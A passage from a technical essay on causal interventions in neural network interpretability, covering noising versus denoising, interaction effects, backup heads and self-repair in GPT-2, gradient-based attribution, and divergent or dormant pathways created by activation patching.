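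Choosing closer prompts doesn't solve the problem. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interactions nearly vanish and the two rankings agree, but NIE leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses three new names. Like the original prompt, the name-swapped prompt contains a repeated name, so patching these heads changes little. Agreement between noising and denoising may therefore mean only that the two prompts didn't differ in a way that tests the component.

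Even the averages can mislead, because an average near zero can hide effects in both directions, as with the drug in model T. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the average PIE.

### Removing several components at once

Researchers usually go on to remove whole sets of components. The single effects need not predict the result, because the removed components can also interact with each other. For two components, noised together in a clean run,

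joint effect of A and B = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the *cross-interaction*. It is the change in A's effect when B is already gone, or equally the change in B's effect when A is gone.

| Output | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of single effects | Remove both | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

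When inputs are removed, the interaction has the opposite sign to INT. An AND gate has a positive INT, but removing both of its inputs does less damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, because removing the first input already breaks the gate.

With more than two components, every subset of two or more adds its own cross-interaction. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million of these terms, so nobody is going to measure them all. It is possible to measure the interaction between two large groups, however. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found these effects on the margin:

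- Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75.
- Removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44.
- Removing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68.

Removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. The cross-interaction is −2.52. The heads outside the circuit raise the margin for the correct name by 1.44 when the circuit is present. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the margin by about 1.08.

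Interactions within smaller groups of heads show which heads depend on which. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head have negative cross-interactions, as we would expect if the S-inhibition heads depend on the earlier heads' outputs. For example, L5H5 and L8H6 have single effects of 1.08 and 1.21, and the effect of removing both is about 0.50 less than the sum.

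A positive cross-interaction doesn't always indicate an OR gate. The negative name mover L10H7 lowers the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 without L8H6. The cross-interaction is positive because L8H6 strengthens L10H7's negative effect, and neither head is a substitute for the other. Researchers also need the signs of the single effects to identify the relationship.

Overlapping components also occur outside the indirect object task. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and should favour endings above 32. Noising the MLP in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and noising the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Noising both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891.

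### Backup heads and self-repair

A component can look unimportant because others compensate when a researcher removes it. This is called *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect after a 2023 paper by Thomas McGrath and colleagues. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a component and its backup as a lossy OR gate. They cite the Hydra paper's finding that backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution, which usually leaves enough of an effect to notice.

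The compensation is stronger in the indirect object circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the three name movers with zero, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also removed the eight documented backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the single effects. In a perfect OR gate the single effects would be zero, so these backups overlap with the name movers but also have some effect of their own.

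Gong and colleagues also measured what each group of heads wrote directly towards the correct name:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups roughly tripled their contribution, an increase of 1.11. The contribution from the other heads rose slightly more, by 1.16, so the usual explanation, that the backups take over, accounts for only about half of the total increase. Some of the rest may come from a negative name mover that stops lowering the margin. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that L10H7 lowers the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed.

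Increased output from the backups doesn't prove that the model relies on it. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and clamped the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Clamping the second gene complex to reveal what the first one does follows the same idea.

They then built a method for finding backups, which they call *conditional co-ablation*. It takes a set of primary components from the researcher and works as follows:

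1. Remove each other component from the intact model, and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary components.
3. Remove each other component again, and measure the further change.
4. Rank the components by how much their effects have grown.

The method scored a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. The researchers then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they used these sets as the primaries instead of the name movers, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The growth therefore seems to depend on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disrupted.

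The 94% figure overstates the method's precision. The method's top eight heads included only four of the documented backups, though some of the others may be real backups that nobody had listed. On other mechanisms, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much of the repair each head carried out. The method also requires a known primary set.

The two papers don't fully agree about the backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that three of the four backups that resemble name movers have almost the same effect with or without the name movers, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02. Another head, L10H2, does behave like a backup: its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 without them. The results may differ because Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with values from a corrupted prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues replaced them with zeros. If so,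 whether a head counts as a backup depends partly on the replacement values. The two teams also measured effects differently.

### Apparent redundancy without repair

A network can seem to repair itself even when its components work independently. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) considers a network whose components add their contributions to a margin, whose sign decides the answer. Patching a component shifts the margin by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while deleting it shifts the margin by its whole contribution on one prompt. Either shift can be larger.

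Suppose two components each add 3 to the margin on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and a constant subtracts 2.5 on both. The margin is then 3.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one.

- Patching either component's clean value into the corrupted run gives 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which flips the answer.
- Deleting either component from the clean run gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and from the corrupted run 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Neither deletion flips the answer.

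The two components do not respond to each other, and their effects on the margin add exactly, so INT is zero. They look like an OR gate when the answer is scored as right or wrong, because patching makes each seem sufficient and deletion makes each seem dispensable, as if the other were its backup. This is another case in which an interaction depends on the scale. Researchers who want to detect interactions inside the network should therefore measure logits as well as accuracy.

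In small transformers that Khemais trained, the more the edited parts interacted, the less accurately the additive theory predicted the effect of an edit. Over 39 edits, the rank correlation between the amount of interaction and the accuracy of the prediction was −0.83.

### Does a weak joint effect rule out gates?

Joint ablations can also lead to the opposite mistake. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. Using sparse autoencoder features, he removed groups of three features singly, in pairs and all together, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. He then computed

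R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where each d is a standardised effect. An R above 1 counts as *superadditive*, or synergistic. Of 5,000 cases, 4,703 were less than additive and only 7 were superadditive. Kendiukhov concludes that the model contains no higher-order gates that need several features at once.

This doesn't follow from his definition. In an AND gate with three inputs, removing any one input destroys the output, so each single effect is 1. Removing all three also has an effect of 1, so R is 1/3. A gate that needs all three features therefore counts as strongly subadditive. An OR gate would count as superadditive, because the single effects are zero and only removing all three inputs has an effect.

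The results are thus evidence against features that fully back each other up, but they leave open whether the model has AND gates. They also don't show that redundancy "deepens" with the number of features. The average R fell from about 0.74 for pairs to about 0.59 for triplets, but R for a pure AND gate also falls, from 1/2 with two inputs to 1/3 with three.

The results don't prove that there *are* AND gates either. Each triplet contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11. If the earlier features influence the later ones, removing an early feature already disrupts the later ones, so the joint effect will be less than the sum of the individual effects. The S-inhibition heads show this pattern with the heads before them.

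The standardised effect causes a further problem because it divides the change in the average by a standard deviation that the ablation may also change. Suppose removing any one of three features lowers the average by 1 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, while removing all three lowers the average by 3 and doubles the standard deviation. The raw effects add exactly, but R is about 0.63 when calculated with the usual pooled standard deviation.

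Kendiukhov also defines a three-way interaction term, which adds and subtracts the effects of all seven combinations. This term equals 1 for both a three-input AND gate and a three-input OR gate, so it can't distinguish them. Denoising could. The researcher would start from a run in which all three features have corrupted values, then restore them singly and together. With an AND gate, only restoring all three would bring back the output.

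### Sorting connections into gates

If AND gates show up under noising and OR gates under denoising, doing both should tell them apart. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build a method on this idea. It searches for important connections between components once by noising and once by denoising, and labels each one by where it appears:

- AND if only noising finds it
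- OR if only denoising finds it
- ADDER if both find it

Noising alone tends to give unstable circuits. Suppose a search considers the two inputs of an OR gate in turn and permanently removes any input that seems unimportant. Removing the first input has no effect, so the search discards it. The second input now matters, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with the second input, it would have kept the first. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and found that combining the two tests made the resulting circuits more alike. With the search method EdgePruning and circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, combining the tests reduced the average number of differences between two circuits by about 90.

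The labels were checked by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR, removing one did little, and for ADDER, removing two did much more than removing one. Part of this result is true by construction, since a connection is labeled OR only if noising missed it. The roles of the heads in the indirect object circuit provide more independent support. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups.

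The labels are less reliable for counting gates. The result depends on how many connections each search keeps, so Chen and colleagues have both searches keep about the same number. But if two lists are equally long, each must have the same number of items that the other lacks. The method will therefore report about as many AND connections as OR connections, whatever the network contains. If a network had 300 AND, 100 OR and 600 ADDER connections, noising should find 900 and denoising 700. Cutting the noising list to 700 would drop 200 connections, and the method would label any ADDER connections among them as OR.

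The three labels also don't cover every case. An XOR input has a large effect under both tests, but in opposite directions, so a method that measures only the size of the effect would label it an ADDER. There is also no label for a connection that strengthens another component's harmful effect, as the connection from L8H6 to L10H7 does.

Removing the combined circuits damages the model more than removing circuits found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuits include more of what the model can use. But they don't reproduce the model's behaviour any better, and Chen and colleagues accept that the contribution is mainly theoretical. The method seems useful for finding connections that might be backups, which a researcher could then test by removing them together.

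### Gradient estimates and second-order corrections

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* is much cheaper because it estimates all the effects from gradients, which one backward pass through the network supplies. For noising, the estimate is

NIE ≈ δ_M · (gradient of the output at the clean run)

Using the gradient at the corrupted run instead gives an estimate of PIE. In the squaring example, the stream is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the gradients are 4 and 0. These give estimates of 4 for NIE and 0 for PIE, but the true values are 3 and 1. The difference between the estimates gives an interaction of 4, twice the true value.

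A *second-order correction* also accounts for how the gradient changes as M moves. For a quadratic function, this means subtracting ½ δ_Mᵀ H δ_M from the first estimate and adding it to the second. Here the correction is ½ × 1 × 2 × 1 = 1, which makes the estimates exactly 3 and 1. But it only brings each estimate closer to the effect that exact patching would measure in the same context. The corrected estimate of NIE still includes INT, and a component whose exact NIE is zero will still look unimportant.

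This limit applies to backup components. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. In their example, a primary component q and a backup b are both normally 1, and the output is q + (1 − q)b. While q is 1, changing b has no effect. The output is linear in b, so a second-order correction for b alone is also zero.

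The second derivative with respect to both components does reveal the backup, because it equals −1 and would be zero for an irrelevant component. Using such terms requires examining pairs of components, and GPT-2 small's heads form 10,296 pairs. Even these terms fail if the output levels off completely. Suppose two components each contribute 1 and the output is their total, capped at 1. In the intact model the total is 2, so derivatives of every order are zero, yet removing both components reduces the output to zero.

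A researcher who already suspects which components are primary can avoid the pairs by removing the primaries and computing the gradients again. Gong and colleagues did this for attribution patching and for AtP*, a version of it with corrections to the gradients. The table shows how often each score ranked a documented backup above another head:

| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change between the two |
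|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 65% | 77% | 91% |
| AtP* | 67% | 78% | 94% |
| Exact ablation | 60% | 76% | 94% |

The change in a component's gradient when the primaries are removed roughly measures the second derivative that links the component to them. Correcting the gradients improved the score by only one to three percentage points, while comparing the model with and without the primaries improved it by more than 25. Even exact ablation did poorly in the intact model, so for finding backups, the choice of context matters much more than the accuracy of the estimate.

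## Interventions that create dependences a network does not normally use

Model T shows how an experimenter can miss a cause. She can also make the opposite mistake if she puts a system into a state it never normally enters and finds an effect that plays no part in how it usually works. Sending 500 amps through a house's main fuse melts it and puts the lights out. But if the current never normally exceeds 60 amps, this effect doesn't explain why the lights go on and off each evening.

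This mistake is easy to make with a neural network because a researcher can set an activation to any values, including values that no text would produce. Later components then receive a state that never arose in training, and their response may have little to do with how the network handles text.

### Settings that are possible and settings that occur

Woodward's definition requires an effect only at some possible setting of the other variables, so it counts the 500 amps as a cause of the darkness. This seems right for questions about what could cause what. For example, someone who wants to know whether editing a model's activations could make it misbehave has to consider unusual states too. But to explain how the model handles text, we need to know which effects occur in the states that text produces.

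The two questions can have different answers even when every number in the experiment comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and answers according to the sign of y. On every input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄.

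Suppose the base input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), so y = 1, and the source input gives (3, 3, −1, −1), so y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. This matches the source's output, so a researcher might conclude that the network normally uses h₂ to determine y.

Under Woodward's definition, h₂ is a direct cause of y, just as the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis even if its two effects cancel. This is useful to know about the pill because a woman who can't become pregnant is exposed to only one of the effects. In the network, however, no input separates h₁ from h₂. Grant and colleagues think such an exact balance is unlikely in real networks. Still, patching one activation and leaving the rest alone can break any correlation between activations, exact or not.

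### Measuring divergence

An edited activation is *divergent* if it lies outside the set of activations that the network produces on natural inputs of the intended kind. Grant and colleagues looked for divergence in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three common methods:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between activations in two conditions
- replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
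- a version of distributed alignment search designed for large models

They measured divergence by the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud of activations would have to move to match another cloud. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations was greater than the distance between two sets of natural ones. They add that this divergence doesn't make the methods invalid.

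Some divergence is hard to avoid even when a researcher swaps coordinates between two real activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the disc. The paper proves that swaps always stay inside the natural set only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others, which means the network's inputs would already have to produce a full factorial design.

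### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is *harmless* if it doesn't affect the claim the researcher wants to test. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, adding 5 to h₁ and subtracting 5 from h₂ doesn't change that layer's output, even if the resulting activations are unnatural. The change would still matter to a claim about how much h₁ contributes.

*Pernicious* divergence can produce the expected answer by a *dormant pathway*, which is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but becomes active under the intervention. Grant and colleagues show how this could happen in a small network with four inputs and three units:

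- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network replaces any negative result with zero and adds the three units to get a score. A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average class-A activation minus the average class-B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this to the class-B activations to make them look like class A:

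| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, so a researcher who looked only at the score would count both as successes. The first patch works entirely through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. The second works through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of the natural class-A activations.

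As a check, the paper suggests moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations. For the first patch this is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is 0, and the paper takes this to confirm that divergence caused the original effect. I find this unconvincing, because the second patch leads to the same point and also loses its effect, although unit 3 played no part in that effect. The point is the average of the two class-A activations, which need not be a natural activation itself, and the network doesn't classify it as A.

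A dormant pathway can also have effects that a test on one set of inputs would miss. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal that can produce a third answer, C. With their weights, this signal must normally exceed 1.25 to change a class-B answer to C. After the first patch, it needs to exceed only 0.75, because unit 3 also contributes to C. Tests in contexts where the signal is weak would not reveal this change, because the patched network answers A there.

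### Searching for less divergent interventions

As a remedy, the paper proposes penalising divergence during distributed alignment search. Suppose a swap should produce an activation that represents a singular subject and the past tense. The *counterfactual latent loss* averages natural activations that have both properties, and penalises the edited activation for being far from this average or pointing in a different direction. Adding a small penalty to the search's usual objective reduced the earth mover's distance in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

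They also tried a version that compares only the coordinates carrying the variables of interest, in place of the usual objective. In a small synthetic network with ten classes, the earth mover's distance along those coordinates was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual objective, and accuracy was slightly higher (99.9% against 99.7%). The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of the search. Searches that produced more divergence tended to be less accurate on those classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

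The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that every dormant pathway stays inactive. The target can also be wrong. The small network above fails to classify the average class-A activation as A, so the penalty would pull edited activations towards the wrong answer.

### Planting dormant pathways

It is hard to test a method for detecting interventions that succeed for the wrong reason, because nobody knows which ones these are in a real network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid this problem by planting dormant pathways in pretrained models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as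 "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, it chooses "he" or "she" after one such as "The king from Paris said that".

Each planted unit activates only when a later layer's input exceeds a threshold along one direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest value any benchmark prompt produced, so the units are inactive on all of these prompts and the model answers them as before. An intervention can push the input past the threshold and activate the unit. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units, the researchers turn them off and see whether the answer changes back.

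There are four kinds of pathway:

- *Silent* pathways consist of new units that write to the output.
- *Hijack* pathways drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed* pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

Two measures of how far an edited activation is from natural ones were poor at detecting wrong-mechanism successes. On the gender task, both did worse than guessing in all four models. Their *AUROC*, the chance of ranking a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, was between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5. On the agreement task, it never exceeded 0.62. Successes that relied on planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change to a planted unit can be enough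 to change the answer.

Liu and Chen get better results by checking the later layers with a method they call *hidden-pathway contribution*. They record each later neuron's range in natural runs that give the same answer, then rerun the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range. If much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, the intervention probably relied on unnatural activity. Among successful interventions, the method scored 0.82 to 1.00 for the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, all of which push individual units outside their natural ranges.

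The high score for silent pathways is partly true by construction. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so limiting it to that range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. In-range pathways are a harder test. For these, the researchers also tried moving each later layer's activity towards similar natural activity before limiting the neurons:

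| Model | Task | Limiting each neuron | Also moving towards natural activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.85 |

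The second method helps in most cases, but on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B neither does better than guessing.

### Why optimised interventions find them

Distributed alignment search looks for the direction that best produces the intended answer, and a planted pathway may produce that answer more easily than the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen ran the search on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, more than half of the effect came from the planted units in 81 to 100% of the successes on the gender task. With in-range pathways, the share was 6 to 25%. On the agreement task, the share ranged from under 1% in one GPT-2 setting to 76% in one Qwen setting.

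The researchers also prevented the search from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model, or any of the 32 directions in which the activations vary most. On the gender task in GPT-2, the search still succeeded on 12 to 26% of examples with the first three kinds of pathway, and every success relied mainly on the planted units. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a network's normal mechanism if the search could have found a dormant pathway.

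They then penalised unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers during the search. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on these three kinds of pathway fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search could not use the genuine directions, over 90% of the remaining successes still relied on planted units.

### What planted pathways show about ordinary models

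The experiments show that a dormant pathway can mislead a standard method, and they measure how well each detector works when the answer is known. They can't show how common dormant pathways are, because Liu and Chen inserted the pathways and chose how strongly they affect the output. According to the paper, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier constructed a case in which patching succeeds through a dormant parallel pathway, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice.

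A planted pathway is also dormant only relative to the benchmark prompts. Other text might push a planted unit past its threshold. Similarly, a natural pathway that is inactive in sentences about keys and cabinets might be essential for a different task, or might matter mainly when other components are missing, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do.

Liu and Chen also applied their method to the unmodified models. Among successful interventions of the usual kinds, at most 0.8% relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Pythia-6.9B, they barred the search from using its usual direction and the direction in which activations vary most. The search still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, but none of these 2,232 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The real signal probably extends over more directions than they excluded.

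In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task relied heavily on neurons outside their ranges under the same restriction. This reliance could reflect natural dormant pathways, but the limits on neurons in later layers may have exaggerated the effect.

The low figures for ordinary interventions are evidence only against the kind of pathway this test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the test detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they did not. It also excludes attention heads and covers only the last position in the text.

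### Whether gentler interventions help

A small shift isn't necessarily safer than a large one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that larger shifts take activations further from natural ones on average, but distance doesn't determine a shift's effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Wes Gurnee that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original.

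A small shift can also fail to reveal a mechanism that the network normally uses. In the small network above, raising h₁ from 0 to 1 turns the first class-B activation into the first class-A activation, both of which occur naturally. The score stays at zero until h₁ passes about 0.67, so a researcher who raised h₁ by only 0.5 would conclude that it had no effect.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They gradually moved the activation at the last word from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. For dissimilar prompts like these, the output hardly changed near either end but jumped somewhere in between. The jump was sharper in larger models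 and after more training. For similar prompts, the output changed at a fairly steady rate.

The direction of the intervention also matters. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far they had to rotate an activation in six models before later layers responded strongly. Directions that represented a concept, such as wealth or gender, generally required less rotation than mixtures of two such directions. The difference was modest. From the curve they fitted for wealth and gender, I calculate that an even mixture of two equally strong directions would require about 6% more rotation.

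A larger shift may leave an activation in a more natural state than a smaller one. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that natural activations lie in separate "basins", and that later layers tend to pull disturbed activations back into one. To make a Llama model continue English text in Chinese, they chose the size of each shift so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. On text from a new source, 6.6% of next tokens were in a non-Chinese script, compared with 8.2% when they used the best fixed size for every activation.

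The path between two natural states can also matter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average activations for the days of the week form a ring in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation around the ring from Monday to Thursday changes the model's answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving it in a straight line takes it through the middle of the ring, and the answer can jump between days that aren't adjacent.

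Resampling gives each part of an activation a realistic value but can still combine parts that don't normally occur together. Finlayson and colleagues tested an extreme case by shuffling every coordinate independently among natural activations, which preserves each coordinate's average and variance. Natural activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, but the shuffled ones often shrank, though they gradually came to behave more like natural ones in later layers. Resampling a component's whole output is less disruptive because it keeps the values within that output together.

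Patching in a complete activation from a real input goes further, and it produced no detectable wrong-mechanism successes in the unmodified models that Liu and Chen tested. But the rest of the network is still processing a different input. When Finlayson and colleagues asked a model why the sky is blue and shifted the first activation of its response into the basin for refusals, the model refused to answer. Both the question and the refusal state are natural, but they don't normally occur together.

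Checking each activation separately can't show whether a combination of them is natural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and concludes that they were well within natural variation. This doesn't quite follow, because 95% of pairs of natural activations had a similarity of at least 0.997. The paper's better evidence is that edits at other positions moved activations about as far without having the same effect.

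### Realistic and revealing interventions

Interventions are useful because they separate activations that normally change together, and doing so may require a combination of activations that no text would produce. If an intervention left every activation as some text would have left it, the researcher could have learned the same thing by running the network on that text.

In the first example, no choice of text could show whether h₁ and h₂ cancel or the network ignores both. Patching h₂ alone distinguishes these cases, but it also produces the misleading result that h₂ determines the answer. Liu and Chen point out that unnatural activity may be acceptable to someone who claims only that changing part of an activation is enough to control a model.

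For claims about the normal mechanism, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating the intervention in different contexts. A researcher can also look for texts in which the two activations differ naturally and, if she finds any, check whether the effect appears there too.
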